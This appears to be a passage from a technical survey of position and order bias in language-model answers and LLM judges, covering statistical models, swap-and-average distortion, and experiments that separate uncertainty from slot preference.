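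Each test also has a practical weakness. A model may not answer "undecided" even when it has no preference, or may give that answer too often, and adding it may change how the model chooses among the other answers. Using token probabilities avoids this problem, but a model that reasons before answering may have settled on an option before it produces the answer token.

Experiments with people have favored a constant push. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked participants which way a striped pattern tilted relative to an imagined reference point. Moving the reference point to the opposite side reversed the correct answer for each tilt. After that change, a bias in how the pattern looked would still favor the same tilt, whereas a bias in responding would still favor the same answer.

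Of the 32 participants, 15 had a significant bias towards one answer. Linares and colleagues fitted both rules to 19 sets of responses with such a bias. In 18 of them, a constant shift fitted better than guessing when undecided. This is evidence about human perception, and language models could work differently.

A researcher could try a similar reversal with a language model by asking "Which is better?" and then "Which is worse?" with the options in the same order. If coming first makes an option seem better, the model should lean towards the first option when asked which is better and the second when asked which is worse. If it has a habit of answering "A", it should lean towards the first option both times. The test would not separate a constant push towards "A" from a default of "A", since both predict the same answers.

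### Why swap-and-average makes preferences look weaker

Researchers often deal with position bias by asking the question in both orders and averaging how often the model chooses a given option. If the gap and the position term are both 2, the model chooses hafnium 98.2% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 74.1%, correctly favors hafnium, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model without a position term to it gives a gap of 1.05, about half the true value.

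In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens whenever the gap and the position term are both nonzero. Averaging the probabilities moves them towards 50% but never changes which option is ahead. Averaging the log-odds would give the right gap, which in the example is 2, the average of 4 and 0. Doing so requires probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them, because log-odds are infinite when the probability is 0 or 1.

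The shrinkage also varies with the gap. Suppose tin is weaker than zirconium by 2, and therefore weaker than hafnium by 4. After averaging, the gap between hafnium and tin appears to be 2.74, but the two smaller gaps add up to only 2.10, so no set of Bradley–Terry strengths can match all three averages. Cai and colleagues prove that this is true of almost any three options with a position term.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out what averaging does to estimates of sensitivity, which is how strongly a judge's choices respond to a given gap in quality. Their model multiplies the gap by a sensitivity *γ*:

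P(first-shown response) = σ(*γ* × gap + β)

Their result for nearly equal responses takes four steps.

1. Let *P* = σ(β) be the chance that the judge chooses the first slot when two responses are equally good. A given response then wins with probability *P* when it comes first and 1 − *P* when it comes second, which averages to ½.
2. The slope of the logistic curve is *P*(1 − *P*) at both of these points. If the response improves by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by about *γP*(1 − *P*)*x* in each order, and so does the average.
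3. A model without a position term treats the average as a point in the middle of the curve, where the slope is ¼. To produce the same rise, its sensitivity must be 4*P*(1 − *P*)*γ*.
4. The judge's net first-slot preference is *D* = *P* − (1 − *P*) = 2*P* − 1. It follows that 4*P*(1 − *P*) = 1 − *D*².

The fitted sensitivity is therefore about *γ*(1 − *D*²). A judge that chooses the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has *D* = 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is about 36% of its true sensitivity. The judge already strongly favors the first response in either order, so a small difference in quality changes its choices less than it would without the bias.

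The result matters because researchers use fitted sensitivity to decide which judges to trust. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) average each judge's probabilities over both orders and then estimate a parameter they interpret as the judge's reliability. A judge with a strong position bias could look unreliable under this method even if it distinguishes good responses from bad ones. In a study of preferences, a biased model would look closer to indifferent than it is.

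The distortion can be worse when the two orders are not equally common. Liu and colleagues calculate the effect for a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 and a position term of 1. If the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons, a fit without a position term estimates the sensitivity at 0.53. With balanced orders and small gaps, the formula gives 0.79.

### Testing the prediction on real judges

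Liu and colleagues tested their formula on existing verdicts from 18 language-model judges, which had compared 45 other models' answers on 990 questions. They used 594 questions to estimate the 45 models' scores and each judge's position term. They then estimated each judge's sensitivity on 198 other questions, with and without that position term.

Three judges had a sensitivity of zero in one of the fits, which left 15 for the comparison. Sensitivity rose for 14 of them when the fit included position, although the confidence interval for the increase excluded zero for only six. The ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed the predicted value, 1 − *D*². The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios was 0.99.

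This match is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The predicted ratio and the adjusted fit both use the same estimate of position bias, so they should agree if the approximation is accurate for the gaps in the data. Their agreement does not show that the adjusted figures are the judges' true sensitivities. There is better evidence for the position term from predicting verdicts on new questions, where adding the term reduced log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, by 14–23% on four datasets.

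Swap-and-average shrank most judges' estimated sensitivity only slightly. The median judge's estimate was 93% of the one from a fit with a position term, but Llama-4-Scout's was only 54% and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. Even with the position term, these two were less sensitive than the best judges with little position bias, so their low scores seem to reflect both bias and a weaker response to quality.

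DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was one of the most biased judges. When shown the same two responses in both orders, it picked whichever came first in more than 99% of its judgments. Without a position term, it ranked 17th of the 18 judges by sensitivity. After the adjustment for position, its estimated sensitivity on the held-out questions was zero, and it was one of the three judges left out of the comparison. The choices of a judge that almost always picks the first response contain almost no information about its preferences, so a statistical correction cannot recover them.

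Including position also changed a ranking of six models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts for comparing chatbots. Without a position term, the judges' verdicts ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding the term swapped only these two, and the full order then matched a ranking from 1,689 human votes. However, it only slightly improved predictions of individual human votes (log loss fell from 0.569 to 0.560).

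Shrinkage alone is unlikely to explain the change, since averaging over both orders does not reverse a single judge's preference within a pair. An uneven design, in which a model appears in one position more often than the other, might explain it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first in their MT-Bench data, so judges that favored the second position would have given it an unfair advantage. They report such a bias, estimating the position term at −0.165, but the confidence interval (−0.253 to +0.076) includes zero. Their verdicts also came from a different set of judges.

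### When comparisons identify a position term

A set of comparisons identifies a position term if only one value of the term could produce the underlying choice probabilities. If two values fit those probabilities equally well, collecting more answers of the same kind will not show which is correct.

Suppose a researcher compares two new models with two old ones and always shows the new model's response first. If the judge chooses the first response more often, the new models might be better or the judge might favor the first slot. The judge's choices can't distinguish these explanations, because raising the position term by 1 and lowering both new models' strengths by 1 leaves every probability unchanged.

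The simplest solution is to show one of the pairs in both orders. Comparing the two new models with each other would also work, even in only one order. Their results against the same old model show how much stronger one is than the other, so any further advantage for the response shown first must come from its position.

Cai and colleagues give the general condition for identifying the position term. The comparisons must link all the options, directly or through others, and include a loop in which the order effects do not cancel. To check a loop, a researcher goes around it from option to option, adding 1 whenever the option they are leaving came first and subtracting 1 whenever it came second. A nonzero total means the order effects do not cancel. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop, with a total of 2.

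Longer loops rely more on the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge's preferences don't fit a single scale of strength, the misfit could look like position bias when each pair is compared in only one order. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids this problem, because any systematic difference between the two results must come from the order.

Even an identified position term β may have no finite estimate. If a judge always picks the first response, a larger β always fits better. Liu and colleagues add a statistical penalty to keep the estimate finite, so its exact value for an extremely biased judge depends partly on the penalty.

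Few swapped comparisons may be needed in practice. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept only 5% of comparisons in the swapped order. A ranking method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the method with a position term remained stable.

### Biases that stay confounded with quality

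Reordering can isolate the effect of position because position changes while the options stay the same. It can't isolate a bias towards something that moves with the option, such as its length or formatting. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a model in which each response has a quality *θ* and a feature *x*, such as being elaborate (1) or terse (0). The judge's bias towards the feature is *c*, so the response's apparent strength is

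*θ* + *cx*

Increasing *θ* by *kx* and reducing *c* by *k* leaves this sum unchanged for any number *k*. An elaborate response with a quality of 1 and a bonus of 1 for elaboration therefore wins exactly as often as one with a quality of 2 and no bonus, in either order and against every opponent.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this in 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. Every size of bias they assumed fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A statistical method can still produce a "corrected" quality score, but only by assuming that quality is unrelated to the feature. If better responses also tend to be more elaborate, the method removes real quality along with the bias. In their simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

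Researchers can get around the problem by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Any preference must then come from the elaboration. In a test with such pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version every time. Alternatively, researchers can check a correction against a small set of responses whose quality they already know.

A judge's preference for its own model family can also be confounded with quality. Liu and colleagues show that if all judges and responses come from two families, the judges' biases can exactly offset a real difference in quality. A judge from a third family can reveal the difference if it favors neither family. Length can be partly separated from quality in their data because the same model writes responses of different lengths. This controls for the model's average quality, but its longer responses may still be better than its shorter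 ones.

The same limits apply to knowledge and preferences. A model might choose zirconium in both orders because the name appears more often in its training data, even if it has no information about melting points. It might also favor one of two charities because the prompt describes it more vividly. A position term would not capture either effect, so both would count towards latent strength. An estimated gap therefore shows how strongly the model favors one option as written, for whatever reason.

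## Experiments that vary how uncertain the question is

Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka proposed in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) that reordering the options changes a model's answer only when the model is both uncertain and biased toward certain positions, and that the favored position may depend on the question. Researchers can test this by comparing questions that a model finds easy with questions it finds hard. Comparing its answers to the same questions with and without the evidence needed to answer them can give stronger evidence that uncertainty causes order effects.

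### Accuracy in the best and worst orders

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on questions about common sense, logic, algebra, chemistry and law, and later added Llama-2-13b. Each question had three to five options. They asked each question in ten random orders, or in all six possible orders if it had three options. They used the answer key to pick the worst and the best order for each question.

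| Model and task | Accuracy in the original order | Worst orders | Best orders | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% | 13.1 |
| GPT-4, abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| InstructGPT, logical deduction | 64.0% | 24.6% | 98.7% | 74.1 |
| Llama-2-13b, abstract algebra | 32.0% | 0% | 85.0% | 85.0 |

The range is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in some orders and wrongly in others, so it is a flip rate that excludes flips between two wrong answers.

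The range also depends on accuracy, because a question adds to it only if the model gets that question wrong at least once. A model that is nearly always right must therefore have a narrow range. A model that guesses at random among four options would get about 94% of questions right in at least one of ten orders and almost none right in all ten, so its range would be about 94 points. A model that always answers "A" would have about the same range, because ten random orders nearly always put the right answer in slot A at least once. Llama-2-13b's 85 points could therefore come from guessing, position bias or both.

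### Evidence that models were unsure when they flipped

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found wider ranges where models made more errors. Their figures for GPT-4 and InstructGPT on the five tasks give a correlation of about 0.81, though the built-in link between range and accuracy would produce some of this anyway. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. But InstructGPT's range averaged 61 points across the tasks, so an overlap of about 60% would be expected even if the two models' flips were unrelated.

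Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then asked the models whether more than one option could be "a highly probable answer". The models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which they had flipped. However, the paper reports no such figure for the questions on which they had not flipped, so we can't tell whether a yes makes a flip more likely. Suppose the models flip on half of all questions. If they also answer yes for 94% of the remaining questions, a yes leaves the chance of a flip at 50%, but if they answer yes for only 20% of them, it raises that chance to 82%.

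The version published in 2024 makes the missing comparison with a different measure, GPT-4's token probabilities. On all five tasks, GPT-4 gave its answer a higher probability when reordering did not change it (p < 0.0001). Its answers also varied more across ten orders when its original answer had a lower probability, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.70. This is much better evidence that reordering changes the model's answer more often when the model is less certain.

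The uncertainty did not always come from a lack of knowledge. One order-sensitive question asked what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, and no further fact about shops would determine which of the leading options, "overpriced" and "expensive", is correct.

### Evidence for position bias

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested for position bias by asking each model to rank the options, then asking the question again with only the top two or three, left in their original order. GPT-4 answered 84.3% of the common-sense questions correctly with all five options and 84.2% with two. The researchers took such small changes as a sign of position bias, but a model without position bias could produce the same result because the leading options never changed places. The test mainly shows that the model had rarely chosen the discarded options.

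Moving the leading options gave clearer evidence. With five options, GPT-4 did better when the right answer came first and its closest rival last than when those two were swapped. On the common-sense questions, the difference was 14.4 points, or 63% of the full range. InstructGPT favored the last slot instead. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found these patterns by inspecting flips on the same tasks, which may have inflated the effects.

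Averaged over all questions, GPT-4 showed little preference for any answer position. The conjecture allows for this, which also makes it hard to refute, because any flip could reflect a bias specific to that question. Some flips could also be due to chance, since there was no control that repeated the questions with the answers in the same order.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, examined the conjecture with 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, which removes the randomness of sampling, and rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position once. They also showed that with *K* options and an average accuracy of *A*, the flip rate cannot exceed *K*(1 − *A*), because every question with a flip has at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can therefore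 flip on at most 20% of them.

Across all model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95. It was still −0.88 among four-option results where accuracy was low enough that the limit had no effect. Models also flipped more often on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The difference between these probabilities separated flipped from stable questions with a median AUROC of 0.85. The figure was 0.76 on questions that a model got wrong in every order, so wrong answers alone don't explain the link between a narrow gap and flipping.

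Some individual flips look different. Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four rotations of the options when Ok and colleagues asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. When heat, the correct answer, was in another position, it received 32–44% of the probability, and the option in position A received nearly all the rest. The model seems to have clearly favored heat over the other options, but its bias toward "A" was stronger.

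These comparisons still involve questions that differ in many ways. Hard questions may be longer, more ambiguous or worse written, and any of these could increase order effects. Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips.

### Removing the evidence

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the evidence directly. They started with 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each one. They called the resulting dataset SQuAD-it-2 and used it in three conditions:

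- **Passage:** the model sees the passage, the right answer and the plausible wrong answer.
- **No passage:** the model sees the same two answers without the passage.
- **Irrelevant answers:** the model sees no passage and must choose between two answers that have nothing to do with the question.

They also used two English datasets that call for judgment. WebGPT supplied 14,346 pairs of answers that people had rated differently. Winning Arguments supplied 807 pairs of similar replies from a Reddit forum. In each pair, only one reply had changed the original poster's mind.

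Each cell below shows how often the model chose the target answer when it came first, then when it came second. The target is the right or preferred answer, except with irrelevant answers, where it is simply one of the two.

| Model | Passage | No passage | Irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.940 / 0.846 | 0.662 / 0.288 | 0.648 / 0.108 | 0.837 / 0.372 | 0.411 / 0.758 |
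| Gemma-3-12B | 0.918 / 0.907 | 0.695 / 0.662 | 0.411 / 0.590 | 0.736 / 0.563 | 0.302 / 0.823 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.930 / 0.909 | 0.765 / 0.612 | 0.616 / 0.262 | 0.791 / 0.490 | 0.321 / 0.808 |
| Gemini 2 | 0.930 / 0.913 | 0.693 / 0.762 | 0.256 / 0.522 | 0.649 / 0.696 | 0.470 / 0.766 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.923 / 0.912 | 0.637 / 0.761 | 0.705 / 0.288 | 0.788 / 0.505 | 0.178 / 0.820 |

If every reply is valid, the difference between the two numbers equals the share of first-slot flips minus the share of second-slot flips. Removing the passage increased the size of this difference for all five models. It was between 1 and 9 points with the passage and between 3 and 37 points without it.

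The questions and answers were identical in these two conditions, so differences between easy and hard questions cannot explain the increase. However, Labruna and colleagues told the model to choose the correct answer when it had the passage, but to choose the answer it considered more correct, or the more plausible one if neither seemed right, when it didn't. They did not test the second wording with the passage present, so the change in wording may account for part of the increase.

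### Problems with the irrelevant answers

Someone offered two irrelevant answers can still know the right one. If the options for the melting-point question were "Tuesday" and "a bicycle", a metallurgist would know the answer but have no reason to choose either option. The condition is closer to indifference than to ignorance, because it makes the gap small by removing every good option.

Removing the right answer doesn't reliably make a model less confident either. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and found that removing it barely lowered their confidence in the option they chose. Answers as irrelevant as those in SQuAD-it-2 might lower confidence more.

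Invalid replies are another problem because the accuracy figures appear to count them as failures to choose the target. With the passage, no model gave more than 37 invalid replies in either order, but with irrelevant answers, Llama gave 1,897 in one order and 1,849 in the other, about a quarter of its replies. When the target came second, Llama chose it 10.8% of the time and gave an invalid reply 24.3% of the time. It therefore chose the first answer 64.9% of the time, almost the same as the 64.8% when the target came first.

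Leaving out the invalid replies reduces Llama's difference between orders from 37 to 32 points when the passage is missing, but increases it from 54 to 72 points when the answers are irrelevant. It isn't clear whether invalid replies should be counted, since declining to choose may be the most sensible response to two absurd options. Labruna and colleagues suggest that future tests include an option such as "neither response is valid".

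They also describe position bias as growing "exponentially" with uncertainty, but three conditions cannot establish that. In exponential growth, equal increases in uncertainty multiply the effect by the same factor, and nobody measured how much uncertainty each condition added. Llama's differences of 9, 37 and 54 points could fit many curves.

### The favored slot changes with the task

On Winning Arguments, all five models favored the second message, by 30 to 64 points. On WebGPT, four of the five favored the first answer. Llama favored the first answer by 47 points on WebGPT and the second message by 35 points on Winning Arguments.

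Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online debates that the stronger argument often comes later, as a rebuttal. They did not test this, and the prompts differed in other ways. For example, Winning Arguments used the labels "Message 1" and "Message 2" instead of letters. Uncertainty might explain why position matters more on such tasks, but not why the favored position changes.

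### More undecided questions or a stronger lean

Removing evidence could increase order effects by leaving a model undecided on more questions, or by making it lean harder towards one slot when it is undecided. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose a model knows the answer to some questions and is undecided on a share *u* of them, where it chooses the first slot with probability *f*. Then

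error rate when the right answer comes first = *u*(1 − *f*)

error rate when the right answer comes second = *uf*

The two error rates add up to *u*, and the second divided by *u* is *f*. The table shows the results for the valid replies. When the answers are irrelevant, none is correct, so the last column shows only how often the model chose the first slot.

| Model | Undecided, passage | Undecided, no passage | First slot when undecided, passage | First slot when undecided, no passage | First slot, irrelevant answers |
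|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 90% | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| Phi-4-14B | 16% | 57% | 54% | 39% | 70% |

For Llama and Gemini 1.5, removing the passage greatly increased the number of undecided questions but hardly changed the models' lean towards one slot. A roughly constant position bias that affects more questions could therefore explain most of the increase in their order effects. A constant bias can't explain Phi-4's results, because that model leaned slightly towards the first slot with the passage, towards the second without it, and strongly towards the first when the answers were irrelevant.

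The calculation treats every error as a guess. Confident mistakes would make *u* too high and pull *f* towards 50%, so the true leans may be stronger than these estimates.

### Newer models

Stronger models change their answers less often on the same questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options in questions from the American law school admission test. The strongest models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed 0.5–6.2% of their answers, while small models changed 25–30%.

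The small models' gains and losses in accuracy balanced out, which the study interprets as random responding rather than position bias. But shuffling moves right answers into favored slots as well as out of them, so a biased model could show the same balance. The models also used the answer letters about evenly, which is better evidence against a general preference for one slot but doesn't rule out preferences that differ between questions.

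*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) varied how close two options were in estimated utility and found position bias mainly when they were close. A small gap suggests that the model is nearly indifferent, so order can affect its choice even when it doesn't lack any knowledge. Models can also change their answer when the order changes even though they are able to find decisive evidence. In *Tampered ML* (2026), model judges often preferred a sound experiment to a deliberately flawed copy in only one order. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 92% of its explanations for choosing the sound experiment.

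Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed more of the evidence by hiding the questions of a Ukrainian exam for judges and showing only the four answer options. For 400 questions, Ovcharov put the right answer in each slot in turn. A model that ignored the content of the options would average exactly 25% accuracy over the four slots, however strongly it favored one slot.

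| Model | Average accuracy over the four slots | Difference between best and worst slot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 50% | 8.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 52.8 points |
| Nova Pro | 27% | 18.0 points |

GPT-5.6 often identified the right answer without the question, which may partly explain its small order effect. Nova Pro had almost no basis for choosing an answer, yet its order effect was only a third of Sonnet's. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% when the right answer was in the first slot to 65% when it was in the last. Sonnet avoided the first slot about equally with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and numbers, which suggests that this avoidance depended more on position than on the label.

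Ovcharov also tested other models on 8,128 hidden questions in their published order. Llama 3.1 8B chose "A" 92% of the time, whereas gpt-oss-120b chose each slot 24–26% of the time. Both scored within two percentage points of what would be expected from how often they chose each slot. The gpt-oss-120b result shows that a model can have very little evidence without favoring one slot overall, but it does not prove that the model would keep its answers under reordering.

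To infer uncertainty from the size of an order effect, a researcher would therefore need to know how strongly the model favours a position on that kind of task. The reversals on Winning Arguments show that a preference measured on one task may not hold on another.

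## Experiments that repeat the same order

When the answer options are reordered, a model's answer may change by chance alone. If a model chooses hafnium 70% of the time whichever metal comes first, two of its answers will differ 42% of the time, whether or not the order changes. In published experiments that repeat the same order, the rate of these chance changes has ranged from almost none of the rate seen under reordering to almost all of it.

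### Subtracting the repeats

Let *p* be the probability that a model chooses hafnium when hafnium comes first, and *q* the probability that it does so when zirconium comes first. If the answers are independent, the chances that two of them differ are:

- In different orders: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- In the same order, averaged over both orders: *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the order makes no difference. Because of the square, small order effects are hard to detect. A shift from 45% to 55%, for example, adds only one percentage point to the disagreement rate.

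The formula also requires repeats in both orders. Suppose a model chooses hafnium 60% of the time in one order and 90% in the other. Two answers in the first order differ 48% of the time, while two answers in different orders differ 42% of the time. A researcher who repeats only the first order would get an order effect of −6 points, even though the order matters.

The two rates must also come from the same number of calls, since more calls give the answer more chances to change. Ok and colleagues made a matched comparison on 535 exam questions with three closed GPT models.

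| Model | Two calls, same order | Two calls, different orders | Any change over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed, with a matched difference of 4.2 points. Comparing its 34.2% with the 16.8% from a single repeat would wrongly suggest that order caused half of its flips. Ok and colleagues repeated only the original order, so these differences could be somewhat too low or too high.

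By contrast, Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option, changes its answer more often when the options are reordered than when the same order is repeated. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the winner changed in 1.4% of 493 repeated comparisons, whereas swapping the options changed it in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested Jev on text classification, with 30 examples from each of three datasets. New orders changed its label in 20.0%, 5.8% and 5.8% of comparisons, while identical repeats changed it in 1 of 60 cases on the first dataset and never on the other two. The samples are small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain these gaps.

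Even a matched control can mislead if conditions change between calls. If a researcher runs one order in the morning and the other in the afternoon, an update to the provider's servers between the runs could look like an order effect. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) warns that this can happen even at temperature 0 and balances the timing of the different orders to prevent it. How questions are grouped into batches can matter too. As part of an audit of demographic bias in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) reran ten model set-ups with differently shuffled batches. Swapping the options in that audit changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

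### Facet-Probe

The broadest audit with a same-order control is Facet-Probe, in which Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that accept both text and images. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and twelve were open models. The audit covered 12 datasets and more than 400,000 trials, and it varied the order of five kinds of material:

| What changed order | Average flip rate over 18 models |
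|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% |
| Ranked documents | 26% |
| Sets of images | 24% |
| Mixed text and images | 50% |

Each question appeared in six orders, and any difference among the six answers counted as a flip. When the answer options were reordered, the closed models' flip rates ranged from 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 to 23% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini, with Gemini-Pro 3.1 at 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 13%. Small open models flipped far more often. In the Qwen3.5-VL family, the rate fell from 79% at 0.8 billion parameters to 27% at 27 billion.

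More capable models in the panel flipped less (a rank correlation of about −0.95). Paruchuri and colleagues treat the correlation as a description of this panel because they estimated capability from the same answers they used to count flips, and because many of the models are closely related.

For the control, they asked the questions six times in the original order at temperature 0 and subtracted that flip rate from the rate across six different orders. For example, if a model changed its answer on 10% of questions across orders and 4% across repeats, the excess would be 6 points, or 60% of the flips. When the answer options were reordered in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the excess was 51–75% of the flips. Order therefore seems to account for at least half of these flips, though many would have occurred even if the order had stayed the same.

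That range is less precise than it looks. It comes from two Gemini models that each flipped on about 20 of 200 questions, and the subtraction is reported without a margin of error. The subtraction also can't show which individual flips were due to order.

Gemini-Flash 3 changed its answer on 21% of questions when the medical evidence was reordered, and on 15% when the order stayed the same. Gemini-Pro 3.1 did so on 20% with reordering and 11% without.

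The control provides little information about the other closed models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models did not accept a temperature setting, so their flip rates may include more sampling noise. In a separate check, three calls in the same order disagreed 6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31% of the time for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. But taking the majority of three calls in each order changed each closed model's flip rate by at most 4 points. Since voting removes some of the noise, this suggests that noise was not the main cause of the flips, although three calls are too few to remove it when a model is nearly evenly split between answers.

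Paruchuri and colleagues also investigated why answers flipped. A Gemini model classified 126 flipped questions from three datasets and labeled 58% as "content rationalization", where a model justifies different answers by the content of the options or evidence. This is weak evidence about what happens inside the models, because the Gemini model was given summaries of the answers without the full questions, and its labels agreed only modestly with those of two other models that classified a larger sample.

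### Why the model's offset is not a slot effect

Paruchuri and colleagues fitted an item-response model, a statistical model that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

log-odds of a given outcome = *α*(*θ* − *β* − *δ* − *γ*)

Here *θ* is the language model's ability, *β* is the question's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The noise term *γ* varies from order to order within each question, and its standard deviation measures how unstable that question is. Orders are numbered from 1 to 6, and the offset *δ* is the same for all questions in a dataset that share an order number.

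The order numbers only count the random orders drawn for each question, so *δ* is different from the position term of a Bradley–Terry model. Order 3 might put the right answer first in one question and last in the next. A steady preference for the first slot would therefore largely cancel out of *δ* and end up in *γ*, the supposed noise. For answer options, the average size of *δ* was only 0.003, against a typical standard deviation of 0.088 for *γ*, but this small offset doesn't show that the models lacked position bias.

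Both terms are also common to all 18 language models. If some models favored the first slot and others the last, their effects could cancel even within a single question. The two terms describe how much instability the models share on each kind of material, and they cannot be used to divide a particular model's flips into bias and uncertainty.

### Confidence, thinking and abstaining

If flips reflect uncertainty, we might expect a model's stated confidence to predict them. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on difficult medical questions by showing seven models three pieces of evidence, one at a time, and asking for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each. They compared each model's flip rate with one minus its final confidence. The flip rate was the higher of the two for every model, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62 points for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

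Part of this difference could come from the measure. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would give the same answer in all six independent calls only 53% of the time. If it reported 90% confidence, it would appear overconfident by 37 points, even though its confidence matches how often it gives its usual answer. The test also varied the order of the evidence, so it doesn't show how well confidence predicts answer changes when the answer options are reordered.

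The effect of longer reasoning depended on the task. On the medical questions, raising Gemini-Pro 3.1's thinking budget from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced its flip rate under reordered evidence from 41% to 28%. When the answer options in MMLU-Pro were reordered, Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate stayed at 10–11% at every budget, and Gemini-Flash 3's varied between 8% and 12% without a steady trend. Extra thinking may help a model use scattered evidence but not remove the effect of option order. However, the two tests also differed in subject and difficulty.

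Paruchuri and colleagues asked whether a system could use disagreement to decide when to abstain. Using the Gemini models' recorded answers, they accepted an answer only when two calls agreed. This left 79.7% of questions answered and raised accuracy on those questions from 62.9% to 64.8%. Taking the majority of three calls reached the same accuracy without abstaining, but required one more call. Two calls also detected only 47–80% of the text-task questions whose answers flipped over six orders. The small gain in accuracy gives only modest support to using disagreement as a warning of error, which other studies test more directly.

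### Judges that repeat themselves but follow position

A judge that always chooses the first response will give the same verdict each time the order is kept and the opposite verdict when the order is swapped. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in real judges. They tested 21 language models as judges at temperature 0, with reasoning turned off or minimized where possible. For most of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times and swapped the order of the responses.

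Two judges had both a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first slot. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for reliability and 0.192 for bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125.

The bias scores are hard to interpret exactly. If there are no ties, only flips can move the first slot's share of wins away from 0.5, and by at most half the flip rate. But Qwen's bias score is about as large as its whole flip rate of 18.9%. Ties might have affected the score, or it may be the full difference between the rate of flips favoring the first slot and the rate favoring the second. In that case, nearly all of Qwen's flips favored the same slot.

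The flip rates support the same conclusion without relying on the bias score. Norman and colleagues describe test–retest reliability as a chance-corrected statistic, but their published scores closely match the uncorrected share of repeated verdicts that agree. Subtracting each score from 1 therefore gives roughly the rate of disagreement between repeats, which can be compared with the flip rate.

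| Judge | MT-Bench, repeats | MT-Bench, swapped | JudgeBench, repeats | JudgeBench, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer about as often when the order stayed fixed as when it was swapped, so its few flips show no sign of an order effect. Nearly all of Qwen's flips appeared only when the order changed. On the same-order repeats alone, Qwen would have ranked among the most dependable judges in the study.

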